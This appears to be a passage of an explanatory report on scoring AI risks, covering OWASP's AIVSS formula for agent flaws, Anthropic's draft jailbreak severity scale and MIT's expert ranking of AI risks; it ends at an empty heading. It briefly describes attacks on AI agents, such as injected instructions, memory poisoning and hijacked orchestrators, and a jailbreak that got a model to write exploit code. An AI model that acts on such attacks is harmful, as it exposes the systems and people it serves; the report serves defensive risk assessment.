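OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, does include harmful manipulation. Its threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A thousand incidents that killed one person each would therefore not count.

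A company could avoid this by setting limits on the total harm over a stated period, such as injuries per year, alongside its limits for single events. OpenAI already has a rough estimate of how many people are at risk each week. It would also need to know how often ChatGPT fails them in real conversations and how often those failures lead to injury.

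## Two scoring formulas for AI security: AIVSS and Cyber Jailbreak Severity

OpenAI sorts the most serious dangers into two levels, and Microsoft sorts security flaws into four. Much of the software industry uses a finer scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In 2026, two drafts adapted this kind of scoring to AI. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a flaw's CVSS score according to how much power and freedom an AI agent has. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) rates jailbreaks by how much they would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

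### How CVSS arrives at a number

To score a flaw, a security analyst answers a fixed list of questions. Some are about how hard the attack is: whether the attacker can work over the internet, needs an account, or has to get the victim to do something. The others are about damage: how far the attacker could read data, alter it or make the system unavailable. In version 4.0, the analyst answers the damage questions twice, once for the system that has the flaw and once for other systems connected to it. A lookup table, which experts built by comparing flaws with one another, turns the answers into a score. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

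A single answer can change the severity level. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker take over a system completely from the internet, without any help from the victim and without affecting other systems. The flaw scores 9.3 (critical) if the attacker needs no account, and 8.7 (high) if the attacker needs an ordinary user account.

This base score describes the flaw in general, so it is the same for a hospital and for a hobbyist's website. It also leaves out whether anybody is exploiting the flaw. Only the data leak, among the telephone company's four problems, could get a CVSS score, as was the case with Microsoft's severity levels.

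### The AIVSS formula

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, released version 0.8 of AIVSS in March 2026. It is for AI agents, systems that pursue goals and take actions through other software, such as sending emails or changing a database.

The premise is that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent. OWASP gives the example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 that lets an attacker send commands to a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an autonomous agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what the data mean and email them to a competitor.

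An assessor rates the agent on ten factors, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In shortened form, the two ends of each scale are:

| Factor | Score 0 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud servers |
| Language | Accepts only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions |
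| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full records of every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory that lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
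| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

A score of 0.5 is for cases in between, such as an agent that remembers only the current session. The assessor adds up the ten scores and puts the sum into two equations:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because attacks on agents often consist of ordinary language, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Its default is 1, so assessors have to show that safeguards work before lowering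 the score.

Take a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, in an agent with a factor sum of 6.5 and the default multiplier:

- The gap between 2.1 and 10 is 7.9.
- The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98.
- Without safeguards, the score is 2.1 + 4.98, which rounds to 7.1 (high).
- With strong safeguards, it is 7.08 × 0.67, which rounds to 4.7 (medium).

The agent's abilities contribute more than twice as much to this score as the flaw does. In such cases, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent, for instance with fewer tools or more human oversight, instead of concentrating on the flaw. Restricting the agent enough to cut the factor sum from 6.5 to 3 would lower the unmitigated score from 7.1 to 4.4, while a partial fix that reduced the flaw's CVSS score from 2.1 to 1.0 would lower it only to 6.7.

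### Testing the formula

The first equation is easier to understand in another form. Let *a* be the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. Before any reduction for safeguards,

AIVSS score = (1 − *a*) × CVSS + *a* × 10.

So the score is a weighted average of the flaw's CVSS score and the number 10. With a factor sum of 9 and the default multiplier, *a* is 0.873. The CVSS score then has a weight of less than 13%, and the entire CVSS scale from 0 to 10 has to fit between 8.7 and 10. Some results:

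| CVSS score | Factor sum | Safeguards | AIVSS score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | None | 8.7 | High |
| 1.8 | 9 | None | 9.0 | Critical |
| 4.0 | 9 | None | 9.2 | Critical |
| 9.4 | 9 | None | 9.9 | Critical |
| 10 | Any | Strong | 6.7 | Medium |

Every flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is therefore rated critical in a powerful agent. This is range compression again, and it is most severe for the agents the scale was designed for. A security team with 40 open flaws in one such agent might find nearly all of them rated critical.

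The top row is also odd, but for a different reason. The formula gives 8.7 to a flaw with a CVSS score of 0, which means that the flaw does no damage. Nobody would report such a flaw in practice, but the result shows that the formula doesn't match the idea behind it. OWASP calls an agent's abilities "force multipliers", and multiplying zero damage should give zero. The formula instead adds a share of the distance between the CVSS score and 10, so it adds the most to the most harmless flaws. A nearly complete repair therefore hardly lowers the score, although it may remove nearly all of the danger.

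Safeguards cause the opposite problem because they reduce the whole score by a fixed percentage. No flaw with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, and none with partial safeguards above 8.3. A flaw that would let an attacker take over everything is therefore rated medium once strong safeguards are in place, below the unprotected minor flaw at 7.1. That order may be right if the safeguards stop nearly every attack. But strong safeguards reduce the score by a third whether they stop 90% or 99.9% of attacks, and a company might want to know which before moving its engineers to other work.

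OWASP says it keeps the factor at or above 0.67 because even tested safeguards cannot cover everything an agent might do. It describes the value as a provisional one that the framework's designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards have worked.

Evidence of real attacks has the least effect on the scores of the most severe flaws. With a factor sum of 9 and no safeguards, a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 gets 6.7 if it is theoretical and 9.4 if attackers are using it. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, the corresponding results are 9.7 and 9.9. Both are critical, so a team that sorts by severity level would not know which flaw to fix first.

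### Whether the order changes

The uplift is meant partly to rank flaws better than CVSS does, and OWASP tells users to prioritise by the AIVSS ranking. But findings with the same factor scores, threat multiplier and safeguards keep their CVSS order, apart from ties due to rounding. The weighted average moves all their scores towards 10 without changing which is higher. The formula can usefully reorder flaws for a company with many agents, since these values would differ between, say, a cautious chatbot and an agent that runs the company's servers. A company with a single agent gets a new order only if the assessor varies the values from flaw to flaw.

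It isn't entirely clear whether the factor scores should vary in that way. Under the instructions, assessors score what the agent can do, which would be the same for all of its flaws. But in the worked examples, the scores often depend on what matters to a particular attack. In one, hostile code hidden in a software library takes over an agent's computer, and the language factor is 0 because the attack does not involve language, regardless of the agent's own interface. Two assessors who interpret the factors differently could therefore rank the same list of flaws differently.

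Assessors who agree on the reading may still disagree on the scores. The telephone company's chatbot answers customers without asking anybody's permission. Its autonomy could be 1, because it works in a live system, or 0.5, because answering a question about a bill isn't critical. Suppose such disagreements lead to factor sums of 3 and 5. If the data leak has a CVSS score of 7.0, its AIVSS score is 7.9 or 8.5, which is high either way. A flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 would get 6.5 from one assessor, which is medium, and 7.4 from the other, which is high.

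All ten factors count equally, although they hardly seem equally important. Accepting plain-language instructions raises an agent's score as much as acting alone in critical systems does. OWASP publishes a table of which factors matter most for each kind of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for the misuse of tools, but the formula does not use it to weight the factors.

### The worked examples

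The examples also show how high the scores tend to be. In the eight below, the threat multiplier is 0.97 and there are no safeguards:

| What happens | CVSS score | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over the agent that directs all the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| An attacker's instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9 | 9.9 |
| An agent keeps administrator rights from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8 | 9.7 |
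| Hostile code in a library takes over the agent's computer | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| One message makes a chain of agents fail | 7.1 | 8 | 9.4 |
| A faked identity helps extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| False data make an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| An employee corrupts the memory of a public-relations agent, which leaks data | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

CVSS rates three of these as critical, three as high and two as medium. AIVSS rates seven as critical, and the other is a tenth of a point below the critical threshold.

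The water example is the best argument for the uplift, because a medium rating seems much too low for an attack that cuts off a city's water, and AIVSS corrects it. But the formula raises the score of the public-relations leak even more, from 5.8 to 8.9, and rates the extortion of one executive slightly above the loss of a whole city's water. Neither CVSS nor any of the ten factors measures how many people an attack would hurt.

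Some of the examples also count the same fact twice. In the example about infecting internal systems, the agent's connection to a company's development tools raises the CVSS score through the questions about other systems, then raises the factors for tools and for contact with other agents. For the water agent, the assessor recorded no damage to other systems in CVSS but gave the agent the maximum score for coordinating with the city's infrastructure. Assessors will need firmer rules if their scores are to be comparable.

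### OWASP's warning about its own numbers

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so a rise from 5.0 to 6.0 may not mean the same increase in harm as a rise from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells users not to average scores, and to treat two flaws in the same severity band, such as those scored 9.4 and 9.7, as equally urgent. Score differences should affect priorities only when they cross a band boundary, as 6.8 and 7.2 do.

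Following this advice would keep the extortion case from ranking above the water supply. It would also make AIVSS a four-level scale, with most of the difficult cases in the top level. The boundaries between levels would then matter a lot, because a flaw scored 6.9 would be handled after one scored 7.0, while flaws scored 7.0 and 8.9 would be treated as equal. As the telephone company's two assessors showed, honest disagreement about a few factors can move a score across a boundary.

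The warning also applies to the formula's inputs. If equal gaps between scores do not represent equal differences in severity, subtracting a CVSS score from 10 and multiplying the result by a percentage has no fixed meaning either. One could defend the formula as a rule of thumb, since it reliably raises a flaw's score when an agent is powerful. A simpler rule, such as moving a flaw up one level if the agent can act alone in critical systems, might do much the same while appearing less precise.

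OWASP is working on a method of that type to use alongside the score. It would adapt Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which an organisation answers a few questions about a flaw and its own situation and arrives at an action instead of a number. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a directive from the US government's cybersecurity agency has already replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for ordinary software with SSVC.

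### The export-control order of June 2026

AIVSS measures the danger that a flawed agent poses to the organisation that runs it and to the systems it can reach. A jailbreak can create a different danger by letting an attacker use a model against somebody else. In June 2026, two of the most capable AI models went offline because of a dispute over one such jailbreak.

Amazon researchers reportedly bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model and got it to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Resilient Cyber.

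The company and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The company tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. It described the case as borderline and close to routine defensive work. The government worried about a leading model's offensive abilities reaching people who would misuse them. The two sides had no common scale for comparing these views.

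Anthropic then trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified. On 30 June Anthropic announced Fable 5's return and, in the same post, proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a fuller draft was published on 3 July.

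There was also a longer-term reason to want a scale. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. If some jailbreaks will always get through, developers need to decide which ones to deal with first.

### The four axes of Cyber Jailbreak Severity

The draft has five levels, numbered from CJS-0, which is merely informational, up to CJS-4, which is critical. Low, medium and high lie in between. Anthropic describes the levels as exponential, with each one several times more serious than the one before. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

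| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on one software flaw only | It works on many |
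| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It requires skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Two of these involve expertise, with capability gain being about knowledge of cyberattacks and ease of weaponization about skill with language models. A jailbreak could give an expert attacker a great deal of help and still be very hard to use, or it could be easy to use but give little help.

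The assessor adds the four scores and looks up the initial level for the sum. But if the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the level would both have been high. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

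This makes the scale a measure of added danger. By contrast, Log4Shell's CVSS base score does not fall because more people have learned to look for the flaw. A CJS level can also rise later without any change to the model, for instance if somebody publishes a secret technique, so developers would have to rescore old jailbreaks from time to time.

The zero rule makes sense for a single decision but works poorly when many developers apply it. Blocking one model from doing what a free scanner does will not stop an attacker, and it will annoy the defenders who use the model to find and repair flaws. But suppose five companies' models can all help with the same attack. Each company can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because attackers could use the other four. All five score zero, although attackers would be worse off if all five companies fixed the problem. The first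 developer to release a poorly protected model also lowers the scores of developers who release models later.

In the June dispute, the scale would have focused attention on how much Fable 5 added to what weaker models could already do. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was about zero and so was the level. The government could have answered that Fable 5 was faster, more reliable or able to go further than the demonstrations did. The scale can't settle such a disagreement, but both sides can use it to identify which test to run. Anthropic had just lost access to its market in this dispute when it drafted a scale that makes the disputed capability gain decisive.

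### Raising a level but never lowering it

Anthropic would let assessors raise the initial level if they think the scores understate the danger, but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a level. A narrow or unreliable technique might produce one very dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The developer might have no quick way to fix the weakness. Or the jailbreak might become much worse when combined with other unsolved problems.

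The first of these reasons deals with a weakness of adding scores, since a jailbreak that scores very low on three axes can still cause a disaster through the fourth. The ban on lowering levels makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing report.

The ban on lowering the level does less to constrain the scores themselves. A developer who wants a low level can argue for a capability gain of zero at the outset, and then no minimum applies. The ban also stops an assessor from correcting a sum that overstates the danger, so over many cases the levels will skew high. That may be acceptable for a warning system. It is more of a problem if the levels determine how many engineers work on each jailbreak, because overrated cases will take time from the rest.

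### When adding scores suits exponential levels

The levels can be exponential even though the scores are added, as long as the four axes measure things that multiply.

Suppose 100 attackers get hold of a technique, and a tenth of them turn it into an attack. Each of those ten can attack 20 targets, and does $50,000 more damage per target than they could without the model. The total added damage is 100 × 0.1 × 20 × $50,000, or $10 million. A tenfold increase in any one of the four numbers would raise the total to $100 million. If each point on every axis stood for a tenfold increase, the assessor could add points instead of multiplying numbers, and each extra point in the sum would mean ten times the harm. Levels in a risk table should be added for the same reason if each is ten times the one before.

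The four axes fit this pattern fairly well. Discoverability affects how many attackers have the technique, ease of weaponization affects how many can use it, breadth affects how many targets they can reach, and capability gain affects how much extra damage they do. The zero rule fits too, because if the added damage is zero, the product is zero whatever the other numbers are. No number of points can represent that, so that case needs a separate rule.

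The method is less likely to meet the other condition, that a point multiplies harm by the same amount on every axis. Suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4, each severity level covered four points of the sum, and each level was five times as serious as the last. A single point would then multiply the harm by about 1.5, since 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5, and going from the bottom to the top of an axis would multiply it by 5. That might be about right for ease of weaponization, but a technique that works on thousands of flaws could easily do more than five times the damage of one that works on a single flaw.

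Adding up the axes gives too little weight to very low discoverability. If a trusted researcher is the only person who knows a technique and keeps it secret, it may be that no attacker has it and that the expected harm is zero for now. But a zero for discoverability lowers the sum by only a few points. On the same assumed scales, this jailbreak with full marks on the other three axes would total 12, the same as one that scores 3 on every axis and that attackers could find without much trouble. It could make sense to keep the secret jailbreak high on the list because somebody else may discover it next month, but the developer has time to fix it properly, while the other needs a response today.

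AIVSS also adds scores, with less justification. If autonomy and powerful tools each make an attack ten times as damaging, having both should make it a hundred times as damaging. Instead, each of the ten factors adds an equal share of the distance to 10. Since OWASP does not define how much worse a 9 is than a 7, nobody can check whether the shares are the right size. Anthropic's claim that each level is several times worse than the last is at least specific enough to test against the damage that real jailbreaks cause.

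### What the critics want changed

Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid foundation but objects that they ignore where the model is deployed, what it can reach and what it can do without permission. Jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that can change a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to add this context themselves and that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

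This is a fair criticism if companies use CJS levels to protect their own systems. It matters less for the June dispute, which was about what the public could do with a model that anybody could use. In that case the damage happens on a victim's computers, whichever company's chatbot the attacker used. The ten AIVSS factors cover most of the missing context, so a company could use CJS to score the jailbreak technique and AIVSS to score its own agent. It should not combine the two scores, because they measure different things on different scales.

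The more serious dispute is about who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers grade reports about their own models, often by criteria they do not publish. A jailbreak that one company rates most severe might be of little interest to another. Developers also have a motive to grade low, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers before release, writes that the developers listen but contest severity and decide alone how quickly to fix problems.

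Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the new scale and want other developers to join in. They also want the scale to cover dangers such as biological weapons. They propose an appeals process in which an independent expert would grade disputed reports by a public standard, and a developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership. Published statistics would include each time a developer overruled the expert, so habitual undergrading would hurt its reputation. Eventually, they would have an independent clearinghouse do the grading, like the one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

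Anthropic has answered some of these complaints with a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The channel requires no secrecy agreement, lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing, and allows them to tell other affected companies, but it doesn't pay them. Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting flaws, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples.

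A severity scale also doesn't help if nobody reads the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the AI company then called xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and included evidence that the model would help with a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six member firms include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, took up the idea. Its executive director described the Forum's work to Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's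 draft.

The clearest change is that the Frontier Model Forum is now proposing the scale. A standard from the Forum has a better chance of reaching OpenAI, which was not among the partners Anthropic named in June. That would reduce the risk that every company uses its own levels, which Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome. The Forum's members also have an immediate use for a common scale. Under an agreement they signed in March 2025, described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they exchange information about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. If each warning came with a level that meant the same thing at every company, the recipients could decide more quickly whether to interrupt other work.

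But the Forum belongs to the developers whose models would be rated, so the move does not resolve the objection about independence. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with a wider membership and suggests OWASP. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to a bias. OWASP would not be fully independent of the developers either, since the founding members of AIVSS include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Independent grading of individual reports, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, would probably improve the credibility of the levels more than changing the scale's owner.

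## MIT's rankings of AI risks by expert judgement and by recorded incident

AIVSS and Cyber Jailbreak Severity each rate a single flaw or jailbreak. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have compared whole classes of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks, in two projects whose results look very different. In one, they asked experts how much harm each class would do over five years. In the other, they use a language model to rate harm that people have already reported.

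### A vote on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study* of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

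The list contained 24 risks, and each expert judged the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five severity levels (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

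The researchers then numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and took a weighted average. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic gets a mean severity of 2.55. These five risks had the highest means under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for that chance |
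|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The five risks in this list are effectively tied, with only 0.05 points between first and fifth. If individual experts' ratings of a risk had a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 80 experts' ratings would have a standard error of about 0.09, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.13. Some of the risks ranked just below these five may also be tied with them.

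Different experts also rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own field, so a risk could rank high partly because the people who study it are more alarmed than those who study other risks.

Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe changes the order. False information falls to eighth place at best, while governance failure (14%), AI that pursues its own goals (about 17%) and environmental harm (17%, according to PPC Land, a trade news site) all move above it.

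The two orders differ because the mean treats the five levels as evenly spaced, but in dollars they are far from even. A severe financial loss is $100 million to $10 billion, and a catastrophic one starts at $100 billion. Suppose experts split their points evenly between substantial and severe for one risk, and evenly across the top four levels for another. Both risks have a mean of 3.5, but the expected loss is at most about $5 billion for the first and at least $25 billion for the second.

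The list also mixes harms with their causes. An AI race, for example, does damage mainly by leading developers to release unsafe systems, and the harm those systems could cause belongs under other headings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding up the scores would therefore count some harms twice.

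### What the scale treats as equal

To compare such different risks, the experts used a scale with ten kinds of harm. Four of them appear here in shortened form, from the version published by MIT FutureTech:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Contained breach of basic data |
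| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
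| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Total surveillance state |

Each row implies an exchange rate between casualties and money. At the threshold for catastrophic harm, 1 million deaths count the same as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. At the substantial level, up to 99 casualties count the same as a loss of up to $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. At the top of the severe level, 1 million deaths count the same as a loss of $10 billion, or $10,000 per death.

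The prices that the study's severity levels imply for a life affect the ranking, although nobody asked the experts to set them and the researchers probably did not intend them. If a life were worth $1 million at every level, a purely financial harm would have to reach $1 trillion, ten times the study's threshold, to count as catastrophic.

Other rows of the scale are just as debatable. If the telephone company's data flaw exposed 20,000 customers, the harm would count as substantial, but a customer's serious injury after bad advice would count as minor. Election interference also counts as minor. The scale equates permanent authoritarian rule with more than 1 million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that the equivalent may be closer to 100 million.

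The scale is partly based on one by Simon Mylius, who also took part in the study. Mylius (2025) describes an earlier use of that scale in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, and explains that it measures severity within each kind of harm, without claiming that equal scores for different kinds are equally severe. The Delphi ranking depends on that equivalence, because it compares risks that mostly cost money with risks that mostly kill people.

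The scale also has a gap between severe, which ends at $10 billion, and catastrophic, which starts at $100 billion. Catastrophic originally started at $10 billion, but in a pilot test with six experts this seemed too low, since some risks already do more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold but decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to complete. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion therefore had to round it up or down, and rounding up would have increased the estimated chance of catastrophe.

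If experts add up losses over the whole five years, $100 billion comes to only $20 billion a year, or about 0.02% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. One expert on false information seems to have reasoned this way, describing $20 billion as the catastrophic level and noting that scams in Australia alone cost around $10 billion a year. An expert who pictured a single disaster would presumably have given a much lower probability. The question allowed both readings because it asked how likely each level of harm was to occur from a risk "over the next 5 years".

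### Where discrimination and toxic content came

Unfair discrimination, toxic content and unequal performance across groups ranked below the top five. The experts gave each of them a 5–10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming pragmatic mitigations.

The experts did not necessarily consider these risks mild. One put 70% on substantial harm from discrimination and 30% on severe harm, citing biased systems in hiring, credit, healthcare and criminal justice. Those probabilities give a mean of 3.3, not far below the top five. An expert on toxic content thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself within five years, but gave catastrophe a small probability in case toxic content coincided with something like a widespread collapse of institutions.

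The scale may lower discrimination's ranking. "Clear to systemic discrimination" is only minor, so a lending system that turned down thousands of qualified people because of their race might count as minor in that column. But experts were supposed to use the highest level that a risk reached in any column, so if the same system cost those people $200 million, the harm would be severe. Two experts who agreed on all the facts could therefore be two levels apart, depending on whether they thought about unfairness or money. As in Australia's assessment tool, a risk also gets no higher rating for doing several kinds of damage at once.

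Another problem, raised by an expert on unequal performance, is that the survey question did not specify what to compare a harm with. The expert's example was a formula that estimates kidney function. It overestimates kidney function for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and the expert thought this might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that many of these patients could not get. The harm looks large compared with a perfect formula, but smaller, or even negative, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

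### How far to trust the percentages

The best-known result of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The paper notes that most established risk-governance frameworks would classify such a probability as "intolerable" and require action to reduce it.

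That comparison depends heavily on the 10% line. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the line. They also give several reasons the figures may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who agree to answer a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

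The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and an average doesn't show this. If one expert in five says 50% and the rest say zero, the average is 10%, an estimate none of them gave.

The percentages can be roughly checked against what happens by 2030. If eighteen risks each have at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by then, the expected number that do is at least 1.8. This holds even if the risks are correlated, although one disaster could count under several headings. If 2030 passes without any catastrophe by the study's definition, that will suggest the estimates were too high, but it won't be conclusive, because correlated risks could all fail to materialise together.

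### Eighth among concerns, twentieth by severity

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. The most common choice was cyberattacks and weapons, which 26.8% of experts picked, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5%. Everyone saw the whole list, which avoids the problem of different panels, but many experts were judging risks outside their field.

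Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th among these concerns but only 20th by severity. This risk includes the emotional reliance that OpenAI looked for among ChatGPT's users. Saeri and colleagues suggest such differences may arise because some risks come to mind more easily, or because experts care about something the scale does not fully capture.

The second explanation is plausible here, because none of the ten kinds of harm is psychological. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot and withdraws from friends may suffer no injury, lose no money and have no data stolen. The researchers recognised a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems. The scale had no column for harm to the systems themselves, so they left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it was unimportant.

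### What the mitigation scenario can show

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell by more for some risks than for others. The later figure for false information and the earlier one for environmental harm come from PPC Land:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations | Approximate relative fall |
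|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 30% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

Risks with higher initial estimates have more room to fall, so the drops of about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics don't show that mitigation works best against them. If every expert halved every estimate, a 20% risk would drop by 10 points and a 6% risk by only 3, even though no expert thought one was easier to reduce than the other.

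Relative falls remove that distortion. They suggest that competitive dynamics may be easier to reduce than environmental harm, perhaps because an agreement could slow a race, while data centres will keep using energy. But Saeri and colleagues point out that mitigations may already be under way for some of the risks, and that their design cannot separate the effect of those mitigations from that of a high starting point or a belief that a risk is easier to tackle.

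The experts may also have imagined different measures. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a specific budget would influence the answers, so one expert might have pictured a new treaty and another extra testing by developers. The researchers did not ask what any measure would cost or whether it would work.

Despite these limits, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* ranks risks in a chart by how much mitigations lower their mean severity. The reductions for the most and least reducible risks differ by only 0.17 points, so much of the order could again be due to chance. A reader could easily mistake the chart for a list of the best investments.

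### Rating incidents with a language model

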